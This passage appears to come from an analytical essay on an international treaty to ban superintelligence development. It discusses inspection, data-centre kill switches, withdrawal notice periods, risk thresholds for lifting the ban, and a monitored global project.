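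Inspectors would have some advantages. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they want to restrict, so intelligence agencies could keep track of most of them. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* also mentions stronger guarantees, such as switches that would let China and the United States permanently shut down each other's data centres. Each country would then have less to fear from cheating, but it would have to trust its rival not to shut down part of its economy.

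The two plans for withdrawal show how hard it is to protect both a country that leaves for good reasons and everyone else when a country leaves for bad ones. Finke's plan protects the departing country by requiring four months' notice, which roughly matches the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far. The country could then leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider that had started building. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* protects everyone else by requiring 12 months' notice and making the departing country give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its chip-making equipment. If that country then tried to build superintelligence, others could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force.

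Successful safety research could also weaken a ban before it is safe to lift. In the model, countries keep to the ban when they think the risk is 20%. If research reduced the risk to 5%, each would prefer to build, even if its rival was certain to halt. A lifting rule might still require the risk to fall below 1%, especially if the threshold reflected losses to the rest of the world and to future generations. Enforcement would then have to be strongest in the last years of the ban, because governments would be least afraid of superintelligence then.

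Scher and colleagues suggest a monitored global project, which could help at that stage because countries that shared the first safe system would gain less by leaving to build their own. Finke cautions that the project could become more powerful than any single member, and that if the ban could end only once a particular country had joined, that country could keep it in force by staying out.
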